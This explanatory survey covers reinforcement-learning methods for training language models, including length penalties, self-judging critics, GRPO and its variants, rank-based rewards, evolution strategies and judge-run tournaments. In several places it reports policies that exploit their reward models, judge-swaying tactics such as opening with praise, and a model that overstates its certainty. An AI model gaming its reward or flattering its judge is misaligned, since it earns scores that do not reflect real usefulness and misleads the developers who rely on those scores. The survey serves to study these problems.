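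### Correcting for length

Answers tend to grow longer under this kind of training, for varying reasons. In Nvidia's runs, most of the growth was in the reasoning the policy writes before its final answer. The judge never saw that reasoning, so it could not have directly rewarded its length. *Nemotron 3 Nano* therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking and compares it to how models learn to think longer on hard problems. Most chat prompts do not need that much reasoning, and the extra tokens cost money.

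Nvidia's correction compares lengths within the group of 16. For the reasoning part of each sample,

w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

so the shortest sample gets 1 and the longest gets 0. Nvidia subtracts the group's average w from each value, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the base reward. It then does the same for the final answers. Take four samples with reasoning of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. Their values of w are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.56, and their rewards change by about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28.

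Because the lengths are relative, a hard problem that needs long reasoning in every sample doesn't cause all the samples to be penalized. It also means the shortest and longest samples are always half a point apart, even if they differ by only ten tokens.

The sample with the shortest reasoning and the sample with the shortest final answer each get a further 0.5 if their own base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. This threshold stops the policy from earning the bonus with brief but poor answers. A good sample that is the shortest in both parts can gain two points over one that is the longest in both, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 5. Nvidia reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues reused this correction.

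In other systems, the judge itself causes responses to grow longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a reward model that gave longer responses higher scores. Its developers subtracted a penalty proportional to the final answer's length and another for reasoning effort.

### A model that judges its own outputs

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used the same model to write responses and judge them, as described in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The model first acts as the actor, writing several responses to a prompt, and then as the critic, comparing them in pairs against written criteria, called rubrics, to rank them. Moonshot used this method for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, but used verifiers or other checks where an answer could be tested more directly.

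Core rubrics describe a good response in general: it should be clear and relevant, keep a conversation flowing, and stay objective without flattering the user. Prescriptive rubrics forbid particular forms of reward hacking, such as opening with praise for the user or the question, or explaining why the response is good. Both might sway a judge without making the answer more useful. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for specific kinds of prompts. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic has some leeway to weigh the others against its own judgment.

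Moonshot first trained Kimi K2 as a critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with the model's latest outputs on tasks where a verifier could mark the answer. This addresses part of the drift problem, since the critic keeps learning from the current policy. The critic can learn to spot a faulty proof from the verifier's marks, but they contain no direct information about which of two poems is better. Moonshot reports that the improvement nevertheless carries over to subjective tasks.

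The ranking becomes a reward r for each sample, and training then minimises

average over the samples of (r − r̄ − τ log(π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)))²

where r̄ is the average reward of the samples for that prompt, π_old is the policy that wrote them, and τ is a positive constant. The squared error is zero when the logarithm of a sample's probability has changed by (r − r̄)/τ. A sample with an above-average reward therefore becomes more likely, as in the policy-gradient update, but the formula also says by how much. With τ at 1, a reward half a point above average calls for a probability about 1.65 times as high. A larger τ calls for smaller changes.

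Moonshot acknowledges in its report that the rubrics may favour responses that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. The prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the core rubrics reward a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. As a result, Kimi K2 may overstate its certainty. New comparisons cannot correct this, because the critic would judge them by the same rubrics. Moonshot suggests that later versions might handle uncertainty more precisely.

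In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. That ranking reflects all of its training, so it can't be used to measure how much the self-judging contributed. Moonshot released a larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

### Stronger policies need stronger judges

Nvidia's later reports suggest that generative judges have reduced reward hacking but not ended it. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained its judge to follow written principles, which let the company steer the policy's behaviour on topics such as safety and the model's own identity. The company used the judge throughout its main reinforcement learning stage, alongside tasks with checkable answers, and again in a separate final stage.

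*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited the weaknesses of their reward models, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. Using judges that reason helped, but substantial failures remained. Nvidia responded by building the new judge from the Ultra model and training it on more data. The exploitation of smaller reward models casts doubt on InstructGPT's arrangement, in which a 6-billion-parameter reward model scored a policy almost 30 times its size.

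Nvidia then trained its chat model in several rounds. After each round, the team tested the model, looked for weaknesses and chose new data to address them. Since the judge follows written principles, the team could change what the judge rewarded between rounds without retraining it. This makes a fault quicker to correct once someone has noticed it.

A judge's test scores do not perfectly predict how well it will train a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared policies trained with judges saved at different points in the judges' own training, and the judge that was most accurate on a fixed set of comparisons did not necessarily produce the best policy. Reasoning did not always help either. Among the 4-billion-parameter judges that had received special training, the policy trained with a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning reached a peak score of 961, compared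 with 803 for the policy trained with the judge that reasoned.

The form of the verdict also matters. Beam's developers compared each sample with an anchor, a reference response to the same prompt, and tried three ways of turning the judge's assessment into a reward. Plain verdicts on which answer was better worked best. Pointwise scores within each group spanned only about a quarter of the available range, so good and bad samples received similar rewards. Rewards based on the judge's numerical confidence exaggerated differences and were close to the maximum even when two answers were equally good.

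The anchor appeared in the same position for every sample in a group. Any constant bias the judge has toward the first position therefore cancels out when each sample is compared with the group's average, as a prompt's difficulty does.

Beam's developers still needed several attempts to find a stable method. In the first, the policy's rating on held-out comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the second, the rating stopped improving early. With the final method, the rating rose throughout training and finished higher than in any previous run.

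## Scoring each sample against its own group: GRPO and its rank-based variants

Nvidia's judge gave each of 16 samples a reward, and GRPO then compared those rewards. GRPO can start from separate scores and compare them with simple arithmetic, so it doesn't need a judge that reads two answers side by side. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a version of PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, that needs fewer computing resources.

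### From a value model to a group average

PPO usually takes its baseline from a value model, a separate network that predicts how much reward the policy can expect from each point in an answer. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it must predict the reward at every token but the reward arrives only at the end of the answer. GRPO drops the value model and uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline.

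One round of GRPO goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of G samples for each question.
2. A reward model or a verifier gives each sample a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. The update applies the resulting advantage to every token in the sample.

As a formula, the advantage of sample i is

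A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one batch of samples can move the policy. For each token, training computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the sample. A token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once this ratio rises above 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops affecting it once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. InstructGPT's training subtracted a KL penalty from each reward, but GRPO adds the penalty to the loss, which keeps it out of the group comparison.

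DeepSeek tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked solutions. The training set had about 144,000 mathematics questions. The policy wrote 64 answers to each question it was given, and a reward model scored them. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition problems of MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese test, although the questions in this stage of training all related to GSM8K and MATH.

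*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each step of the reasoning. It normalizes the step scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. A faulty step therefore counts against the tokens in that step and all earlier ones, but not against later steps.

GRPO became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions. DeepSeek scored the samples with simple rules instead of a reward model. A sample earned one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 samples each. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose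 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and its most common answer was used.

DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. R1 also had to handle requests with no checkable answer, so DeepSeek used reward models for those, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage. Training on those rewards for longer led to reward hacking. Comparing samples within a group doesn't prevent this, since a sample that exploits a flaw in the reward model still scores above its group's average.

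### Dividing by the standard deviation

With a verifier that returns 1 or 0, the advantages depend only on p, the share of correct samples in the group. A correct sample gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of 16, if one sample is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. If eight are correct, each correct sample gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If 15 are correct, the wrong sample gets −3.87.

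The division makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant. A verifier that returns 100 or 0 produces the same advantages as one that returns 1 or 0, so developers don't have to adjust the learning rate when they change the reward. But the division also enlarges meaningless differences. If a reward model gives two samples 0.801 and 0.800, their advantages are +1 and −1, just as if one had been right and the other wrong.

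Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much influence each question has. One way to measure that influence is to add up the sizes of the question's 16 advantages, ignoring their signs. With the average subtracted but no division, a question that the policy solves half the time has a total of 8, and a question it solves once in 16 attempts has a total of 1.9, or 23% as much. With the division, the totals are 16 and 7.7, so the harder question has 48% as much influence. Very easy questions gain in the same way. Liu and colleagues show that this weighting does not follow from the goal of maximizing the average reward. They add that reinforcement learning systems normally compute the standard deviation over a whole batch, which does not change the questions' relative influence.

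Liu and colleagues found another bias in the original formula, which averages over the tokens of each sample before averaging over samples. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 5,000, each have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.002 and each token of the long one −0.0002. Training discourages the long answer's tokens less, so the policy drifts towards long wrong answers. Among correct answers, the same averaging favours short ones. They found the same division by length in all five popular open-source PPO programs they examined, even though PPO's formula doesn't include it.

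Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is then the reward minus the group average, as in the goldfish example. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward had nearly stopped rising, but not under Dr. GRPO. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up. This supports the objection about length. It may also partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, which had been a puzzle. Some of that growth may have come from the formula rather than from better reasoning. The test is weaker evidence about the standard deviation, because the team removed both divisions at once.

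It is also unclear whether giving hard questions extra weight is a mistake. A correct answer to a question that the policy nearly always gets wrong is rare, and it may teach more than another correct answer to an easy one. For this reason, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of correct samples on hard prompts beyond what the usual formula gives them. Dr. GRPO better matches the goal of high average accuracy on the training questions, but developers who care more about the hardest questions the model can solve may want a different weighting.

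### Groups in which every sample gets the same reward

If all 16 samples are correct, or all 16 are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The group then has no effect on the weights apart from any KL penalty, even though generating it took as much computation as any other group.

Such groups are common. If the policy solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G samples carries no signal is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With 16 samples, this chance is almost zero when p is 50%, 44% when p is 5% or 95%, and 85% when p is 1%. As the policy masters more of its training questions, fewer groups contribute to each update, so the updates become noisier.

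*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a remedy called dynamic sampling. The system draws more questions than it needs, discards every group whose samples are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. The extra sampling adds less time than it might seem to, because each round has to wait for the longest answers anyway.

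The team started from plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 30% on AIME 2024, and added changes one at a time. The score rose to 42% after the team improved the handling of answers that ran over the length limit, loosened the cap on rising token probabilities and weighted every token equally. Dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model in twice as many training steps. Since the team added dynamic sampling last, its effect without the other changes could be larger or smaller.

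The looser cap addresses a related problem. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it stops affecting the update, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100% without reaching the cap. Unlikely tokens therefore gain probability slowly, and the team found that the samples in some groups became nearly identical, leaving little to compare. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 kept the samples more varied.

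*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no benefit from dynamic sampling. In its experiments with groups of eight, the training objective rose but accuracy on the task did not, and each step took more compute. Its explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. But DAPO's rule keeps or discards each group as a whole, so this result may be about a different procedure.

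*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding tied groups keeps useless samples out of the update but recovers nothing from the discarded questions. Because every question gets the same number of samples, the hardest ones are almost always discarded, and training concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. One alternative is to vary the number of samples per question. For a question with a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one correct answer is 15% with 16 samples and 47% with 64. Another option is to have a judge model compare the tied samples, as Reasoning Arena does.

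### Keeping only the order

Exact ties are rare when the rewards come from a reward model. But a reward model learns from choices, which reveal little about the size of the gaps between answers, and GRPO uses those gaps. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep only the order. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, sorts the samples in a group by reward and spaces the advantages evenly between 2 and −2:

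advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

The best sample has rank 1. For a group of four with rewards of 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10, the three methods give these advantages:

| Reward | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.25 | +0.79 | +2.00 |
| 0.80 | +0.15 | +0.48 | +0.67 |
| 0.79 | +0.14 | +0.45 | −0.67 |
| 0.10 | −0.55 | −1.72 | −2.00 |

GRPO makes the third sample more likely because its reward of 0.79 is well above the average of 0.65, while GOPO makes it less likely because it ranked third out of four. Its reward is only 0.01 below the second sample's, a difference that could easily be an error by the reward model, but the gap between their advantages is more than 40 times as large under GOPO as under GRPO.

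Ranking does protect the update from extreme scores. If the last reward were −5 instead of 0.10, GRPO would give the other three samples advantages between 0.56 and 0.61, and training would barely distinguish the best from the third best. GOPO's advantages would stay the same. In Lazear and Rosen's terms, GOPO awards fixed prizes by rank, while GRPO sets each sample's advantage by its distance from the group average.

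GOPO doesn't suit a verifier that returns only right or wrong, because its formula gives every sample its own rank and would have to break ties arbitrarily. In a group of eight wrong answers, one would still receive +2. Choi and colleagues propose the method only for tasks without a checkable answer.

The experiments comparing GOPO with GRPO used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with 128 prompts per step and eight samples per prompt. The tasks were summarizing forum posts (the TL;DR dataset), chatting (UltraChat) and following instructions with checkable constraints, such as a ban on commas (IFEval). Throughout training, GOPO policies earned higher average rewards than GRPO policies on both training prompts and new ones. Higher reward alone is weak evidence of quality, because both methods trained the policy to score well on the same reward model.

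The more informative test on summaries and chat used GPT-5 as a judge. GPT-5 compared answers from the two policies after the same number of training steps, shown in random order, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The policy that won on more criteria won the comparison. GOPO won 46–62% of comparisons across model sizes, training stages and sampling temperatures, which control how random the policy's choices are. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it won 52–61% on summaries and 46–59% on chat. Averaged over the last checkpoint of every model on both tasks, it won 54%.

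GOPO's advantage is small. Choi and colleagues write that GOPO is guaranteed to do at least as well as GRPO whenever training stops, but their results don't support this. On chat, the largest model's win rate was below 50% in five of the 24 combinations of checkpoint and temperature. On IFEval, where a program checks the constraints, GOPO reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

### Faster learning or larger steps?

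The paper also claims that GOPO learns twice as fast as GRPO. On summaries, for example, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO policy reached GRPO's best reward on new prompts in 100 steps, while GRPO needed about 200. GPT-5 rated the step-100 GOPO policy better than the final GRPO policy in 52% of comparisons, so the two were about equally good.

A theorem in the same paper suggests another explanation. GRPO's division by the standard deviation means that the average of the squared advantages in a group is always 1. For GOPO, the average is

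4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

which is 2.22 for four samples and 1.71 for eight. Choi and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient, for given advantages, is proportional to this number. With eight samples, GOPO's variance is therefore 71% higher, and the typical random error in its gradient is 31% larger. Extra variance by itself makes an update less reliable, so it can't be what speeds up learning. But larger advantages also strengthen the useful part of the gradient, and that can make a policy improve in fewer steps.

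When rewards are evenly spaced, GOPO is equivalent to GRPO with a larger step. For example, if four samples have rewards of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, GRPO's advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. GOPO's are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, which are 1.49 times as large. For a group of eight, the factor is 1.31.

Choi and colleagues did not match the step sizes. They report one learning rate, 10⁻⁶, and no adjustment for the larger advantages. They do stop training the larger models when their KL divergence from the starting model reaches a fixed level, but this makes models of different sizes comparable, not the two methods. On summaries, the GOPO policies moved away from the starting model faster than the GRPO policies. They say the larger gradients are consistent with both this movement and the faster learning.

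It is hard to say how much of the speed-up comes from step size. If progress were proportional to the size of the advantages, a factor of 1.31 would explain only part of a twofold speed-up. Adam, a common optimizer in this work, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so it would cancel much of a uniform increase. Even with Adam, larger advantages would make the KL penalty relatively weaker, and the policy could move further. A fairer experiment would multiply GRPO's advantages by 1.31, or tune the learning rate separately for each method, and compare policies at the same KL divergence as well as at the same step. Until someone does this, the results show that GOPO worked slightly better than GRPO at one setting, but not that discarding the size of the gaps helped.

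The ranks need not come from a reward model's scores either. ArenaRL, for example, gets them from tournaments between the samples.

### Ranking copies with different weights

Evolution strategies, which score copies of a model with slightly different weights, used ranks long before GOPO. In the basic version,

new weights = old weights + α/(nσ) × sum over the n copies of F_i × ε_i

where ε_i is the noise for copy i, σ sets the size of the noise, F_i is the copy's score and α is the learning rate. A single extreme score can dominate the sum. If four copies of a game-playing model score 10, 11, 12 and 5,000, the update will mostly follow the noise of the fourth, even if that copy was just lucky.

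*Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) solved this by sorting the copies and giving each a fixed weight for its rank. Any change to the scoring that preserves the order then leaves the update unchanged. The exact weights made little difference, as long as they were based on ranks and better copies got larger weights.

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI used ranks when they applied the method to larger neural networks. They reported that ranking removed the influence of outliers and made training less likely to get stuck early in a mediocre solution. Their system used up to 1,440 parallel workers, which needed to exchange only scores, not full gradients, and it taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes. One hour of this training beat a day of training with an established reinforcement learning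 method on 23 Atari games and did worse on 28.

Most recent work on language models has dropped the ranks. Qiu and colleagues, whose method of 30 noisy copies did well on the Countdown puzzle, left out the rank transformation to keep the algorithm simple and standardized the scores as GRPO does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also standardizes its scores this way. It uses evolution strategies because its reward depends on how the model's answer to a question fits with its separate answer about whether it knows.

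Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) offer a choice between standardized scores and ranks in *EA4LLM*. Their rank weights are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, so each is exactly half the advantage GOPO gives the same rank. However, ranking is off in the standard setup, which they used to train models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict text.

The largest populations are in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025). Its method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix from two much thinner matrices, so one GPU can run a great many copies at once. One experiment used more than a million copies. To score copies on reasoning problems, EGGROLL subtracts the population's average on each question and divides by the same standard deviation for every question. This corrects for each question's difficulty without giving very easy and very hard questions the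 extra weight that Liu and Chen's team criticized in GRPO.

On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV model trained with EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. RWKV's design needs little memory for each answer, which makes large populations easier to run. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter RWKV model improved from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 after 12 hours of training on 32 GPUs.

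None of these language-model studies relies on ranks for its main results. One likely reason is that a copy's score is often its accuracy over a batch of questions. Accuracy is always between 0 and 1, so ranking isn't needed to limit the influence of very large scores.

The latest improvement to EGGROLL changes the baseline instead. EGGROLL's standard program tests each noise pattern twice, adding it to the weights once and subtracting it once, and uses the difference between the two scores. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, test each pattern only once and subtract the average score of all the other copies. This is the strict form of the group baseline, and before any standardization it gives the same update on average as the paired tests. The saved computation is used for more noise patterns or more training steps. In 14 comparisons with equal training time, on models of up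 to 14 billion parameters, the new version did significantly better in 11 and significantly worse in none. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gains over EGGROLL were 7.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 8.1 on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH.

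## Tournaments between attempts, decided by a judge model

GOPO takes its ranks from a reward model's scores. A judge model can also rank samples by comparing them directly, but comparing every pair in a group of 16 takes 120 judgments, as it did for Nemotron-Cascade 2. A knockout tournament among the same 16 finds a winner in 15 matches.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested knockouts and other tournament formats as a source of rewards. The team, based mainly at Alibaba, was training agents, models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a map search. One request was for a two-day hiking trip from Chengdu for two people who like photography, with a budget of 600 yuan each. Many plans could be good, so no verifier can mark them right or wrong.

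### Scores that bunch together

For such tasks, a judge model usually gives each plan a pointwise score, which GRPO compares with the group's average. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works less well as the policy improves, because the plans become more alike and the judge gives nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The judge is also inconsistent. When it scored the same plans for one request several times, its scores for a single plan varied about as much as its scores for different plans.

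Suppose the true quality of the plans and the judge's random error each have a standard deviation of 0.02. Half of the variance in the scores then comes from error. If training makes the plans more alike and the standard deviation of their true quality falls to 0.01, error accounts for 80% of the variance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the advantages are equally large in both cases. The policy therefore keeps taking steps of the same size, but their direction depends increasingly on random error.

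Ranks can't bunch together, because eight samples always fill eight places, even when all the plans are equally good. A tournament therefore helps only if the judge is better at comparing two similar plans than at scoring them separately. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier research on preferences for the claim that it is. Their own repeated test covers only scores.

### Judging each pair twice

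In each comparison, the judge reads the request, both attempts and a list of criteria. For travel planning, it grades the tool calls on breadth, relevance and detail, and the final plan on relevance, feasibility, detail and clarity. The tool calls make up 60% of an attempt's overall score and the plan 40%. For research reports, the tool calls and the report count equally, and for writing tasks the finished text counts for 60%.

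The judge then repeats the comparison with the attempts in the opposite order, and the training program adds each attempt's two scores. Suppose the judge gives plan A 7.4 and plan B 7.1 when it reads A first, then gives A 6.9 and B 7.6 when it reads B first. A wins the first comparison, but B wins overall by 14.7 to 14.3. These scores are consistent with a judge that rates A at 6.9 and B at 7.1 but adds half a point to whichever plan it reads first. Using both orders cancels a constant preference for one position but doubles the number of calls to the judge.

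### Five formats and their costs

The team trained a policy with each of five formats, using groups of eight:

- **All pairs.** Every sample meets every other, and the share of matches won decides the ranking. The team treated this format as the standard for the others.
- **Anchor only.** The policy writes one sample, the anchor, by always choosing its most likely next token. It writes the others with more randomness, and the judge compares each of them only with the anchor.
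- **Swiss system.** In each round, samples with the same record of wins and losses meet. The number of wins decides the ranking, and the opponents' wins break ties.
- **Double elimination.** A sample drops out after its second loss. The initial draw is random.
- **Seeded single elimination.** Comparisons with the anchor give a provisional ranking, which determines who meets whom in a knockout.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 samples | Comparisons for 16 samples | Test win rate after training |
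|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

The test win rate is the share of non-tied comparisons in which judge models preferred the trained policy's attempt to one by a strong commercial model. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 16.4%.

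Seeded elimination almost matched all pairs with half as many comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues chose it for their main experiments. However, the test had only 250 requests, so each win rate has a sampling error of about three percentage points. The result also depends heavily on one of the five kinds of task, finding places near a given location, where seeded elimination won 69.9% of comparisons and the anchor-only format won 41.3%. On the other four tasks, seeded elimination had the lowest average of all five formats, at 23.2%, while the anchor-only format averaged 24.4% with half as many comparisons as seeded elimination. The experiment gives good reason not to compare all pairs, but only weak evidence that seeded elimination is the best alternative.

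### Eight samples in a seeded knockout

A group of eight goes through the format like this:

1. The judge compares seven samples with the anchor. The anchor's score is its average over the seven comparisons. Sorting all eight scores gives the seeds, from 1 for the best to 8 for the worst.
2. In the first round, seed 1 meets seed 8, 3 meets 6, 4 meets 5, and 2 meets 7. Suppose seed 5 beats seed 4 and the higher seeds win the other matches.
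3. In the semifinals, seed 1 meets seed 3 and seed 5 meets seed 2. Suppose seeds 3 and 2 win.
4. Seed 3 beats seed 2 in the final.

Seed 3 takes first place and seed 2 second. Seeds 1 and 5, the losing semifinalists, take third and fourth, and the four first-round losers take fifth through eighth. Among samples that lost in the same round, those with higher total scores from all their comparisons rank higher.

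The reward falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last:

reward = 1 − (place − 1)/(N − 1)

where N is the number of samples. GRPO's formula then turns the rewards into these advantages:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

These advantages are GOPO's divided by 1.31. The winner of a group of eight always gets an advantage of about 1.53, regardless of how good the plans are or how close the final was. The update is the same as GRPO's, except that it skips text returned by the tools, which the policy did not write.

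Seeding matters because a knockout can rank the second-best sample too low. In a random draw of eight, the best two samples have a one-in-seven chance of meeting in the first round. The loser can then finish no higher than fifth, with an advantage of −0.22 instead of +1.09. Seeding keeps strong samples apart if the comparisons with the anchor have identified them.

The format still uses numerical scores. Matches alone decide only the top two places, and the other six depend partly on scores that the judge gave in comparisons with different opponents. Those scores can suffer from the inconsistency that the tournament was meant to avoid. The published algorithm also awards a tied match to the second sample listed, which in the first round is always the lower seed.

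### The main results

For the main travel experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained it to imitate 2,600 examples from stronger models. They then trained it with ArenaRL on 1,626 more requests, using groups of 16 attempts. The judge was Qwen3-Max, a much larger model.

The policy trained with ArenaRL won 41.8% of its test comparisons. A policy trained by GRPO on pointwise scores won 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of four commercial models tested, won 31.6%. Group size had a large effect on ArenaRL, which won only 20.8% with groups of two and 32.5% with groups of eight.

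On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%. These figures exclude requests for which the model failed to produce a valid report, often because it ran out of space for text. ArenaRL produced valid reports for 99 of the 100 test requests and GRPO for only 17, down from 32 before reinforcement learning. GRPO's win rate is therefore a rough estimate, and its failure to produce valid reports for most requests is a serious weakness in itself.

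The hiking request shows the kind of improvement the judge could reward. Before training with ArenaRL, the model's plan had the travellers return to Chengdu on the first evening and go back to the mountain the next morning. After training, the plan had them stay overnight in a town at the foot of the mountain, at an estimated total of 460–610 yuan each. The model also made eight tool calls instead of five, looking up the sights one by one.

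### How much did the tournament contribute?

The comparison with GRPO changed both the ranking method and what the judge received. ArenaRL's judge received the whole attempt, including the tool calls, while GRPO's judge received only the final answer. GRPO training therefore didn't directly reward better tool use, which made up 60% of the judge's score in ArenaRL's travel training. A fairer baseline would score each whole attempt on its own.

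The tests also resembled ArenaRL's training. Judges again compared attempts in pairs, considered both the tool use and the answer, and used the same seven criteria for research reports. One of the two test judges, Qwen3-Max, was also the training judge, and the published win rates average its verdicts with those of the other, Claude 4 Sonnet.

These problems probably don't explain the whole gap. On the four research criteria that concern only the answer, ArenaRL's average win rate was 57.9% and GRPO's was 21.3%. ArenaRL also did better on three writing benchmarks that score each text individually, averaging 80.3 against GRPO's 73.6. In a separate check, the judge models agreed with people 73.9% of the time.

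*RankBuffer* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training the same 8-billion-parameter model with several reward methods. The tasks were chat and writing requests without tools, so the judge evaluated the same kind of material under every method. Every method also used the same judge, number of training steps and group size of eight. The model averaged 35.0 on four benchmarks before training, 53.1 after GRPO with pointwise scores and 57.5 after ArenaRL. The improvement from GRPO was thus about 80% of the improvement from ArenaRL. ArenaRL's judge processed 155 million tokens during training, compared with 25 million for GRPO's.

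The same judge model scored the benchmarks, so part of both gains may reflect its biases. Even so, this experiment suggests that tournaments give a useful but moderate gain over pointwise scores, and that much of the difference in the travel experiment had other causes. It doesn't show how large the gain would be for agents, whose attempts are longer and harder to score.

### Repeating the tournament

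The result of a single knockout depends heavily on the draw. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, tried to reduce this dependence by running several knockouts on the same samples and adding up the results. Their policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, searched the web and wrote eight research reports for each question.

Each repeat of the tournament starts with a random draw. In the simpler version, a judge model compares samples in pairs and picks each winner using criteria written for that question. Each win earns one point, and only winners advance. After one knockout tournament with eight samples, the champion has three points, the runner-up two, the losing semifinalists one each, and the other four none. Repeating the tournament with new draws can separate those four.

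The training program rescales the total points so that the best sample in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It adds another point for a correctly formatted answer, then applies GRPO's formula. If every answer has the correct format, a single knockout gives advantages of +2.02 for the champion, +1.07 for the runner-up, +0.12 for the semifinalists and −0.83 for the rest. The champion gets a larger advantage than in ArenaRL, and half the group gets the same lowest advantage.

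In a second version, the judge picks the best two of four samples, and the tournament stops when two remain. A repeat takes three judgments instead of seven. Yang and colleagues trained both versions with different numbers of repeats and tested the policies on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training questions:

| Repeats | Pairs, first pass | Pairs, second pass | Fours, first pass | Fours, second pass |
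|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

Scores go up and down as the number of repeats increases, whereas they should rise steadily and then level off if repeats mainly averaged out the luck of the draw. Three repeats with pairs gave the best result after the first pass and the worst pairs result after the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that different tournaments suit different stages of training, but each result comes from a single training run, so the pattern could also be chance variation between runs.

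The best tournament score, 55.09, was 4.38 points above the strongest baseline after the second pass. That baseline was GDPO, a pointwise method that standardizes the scores on each criterion before combining them, and it scored 50.71. The abstract gives the gain over the strongest baseline as 4.52 points, but that is the gain over comparing all pairs, which scored 50.57.

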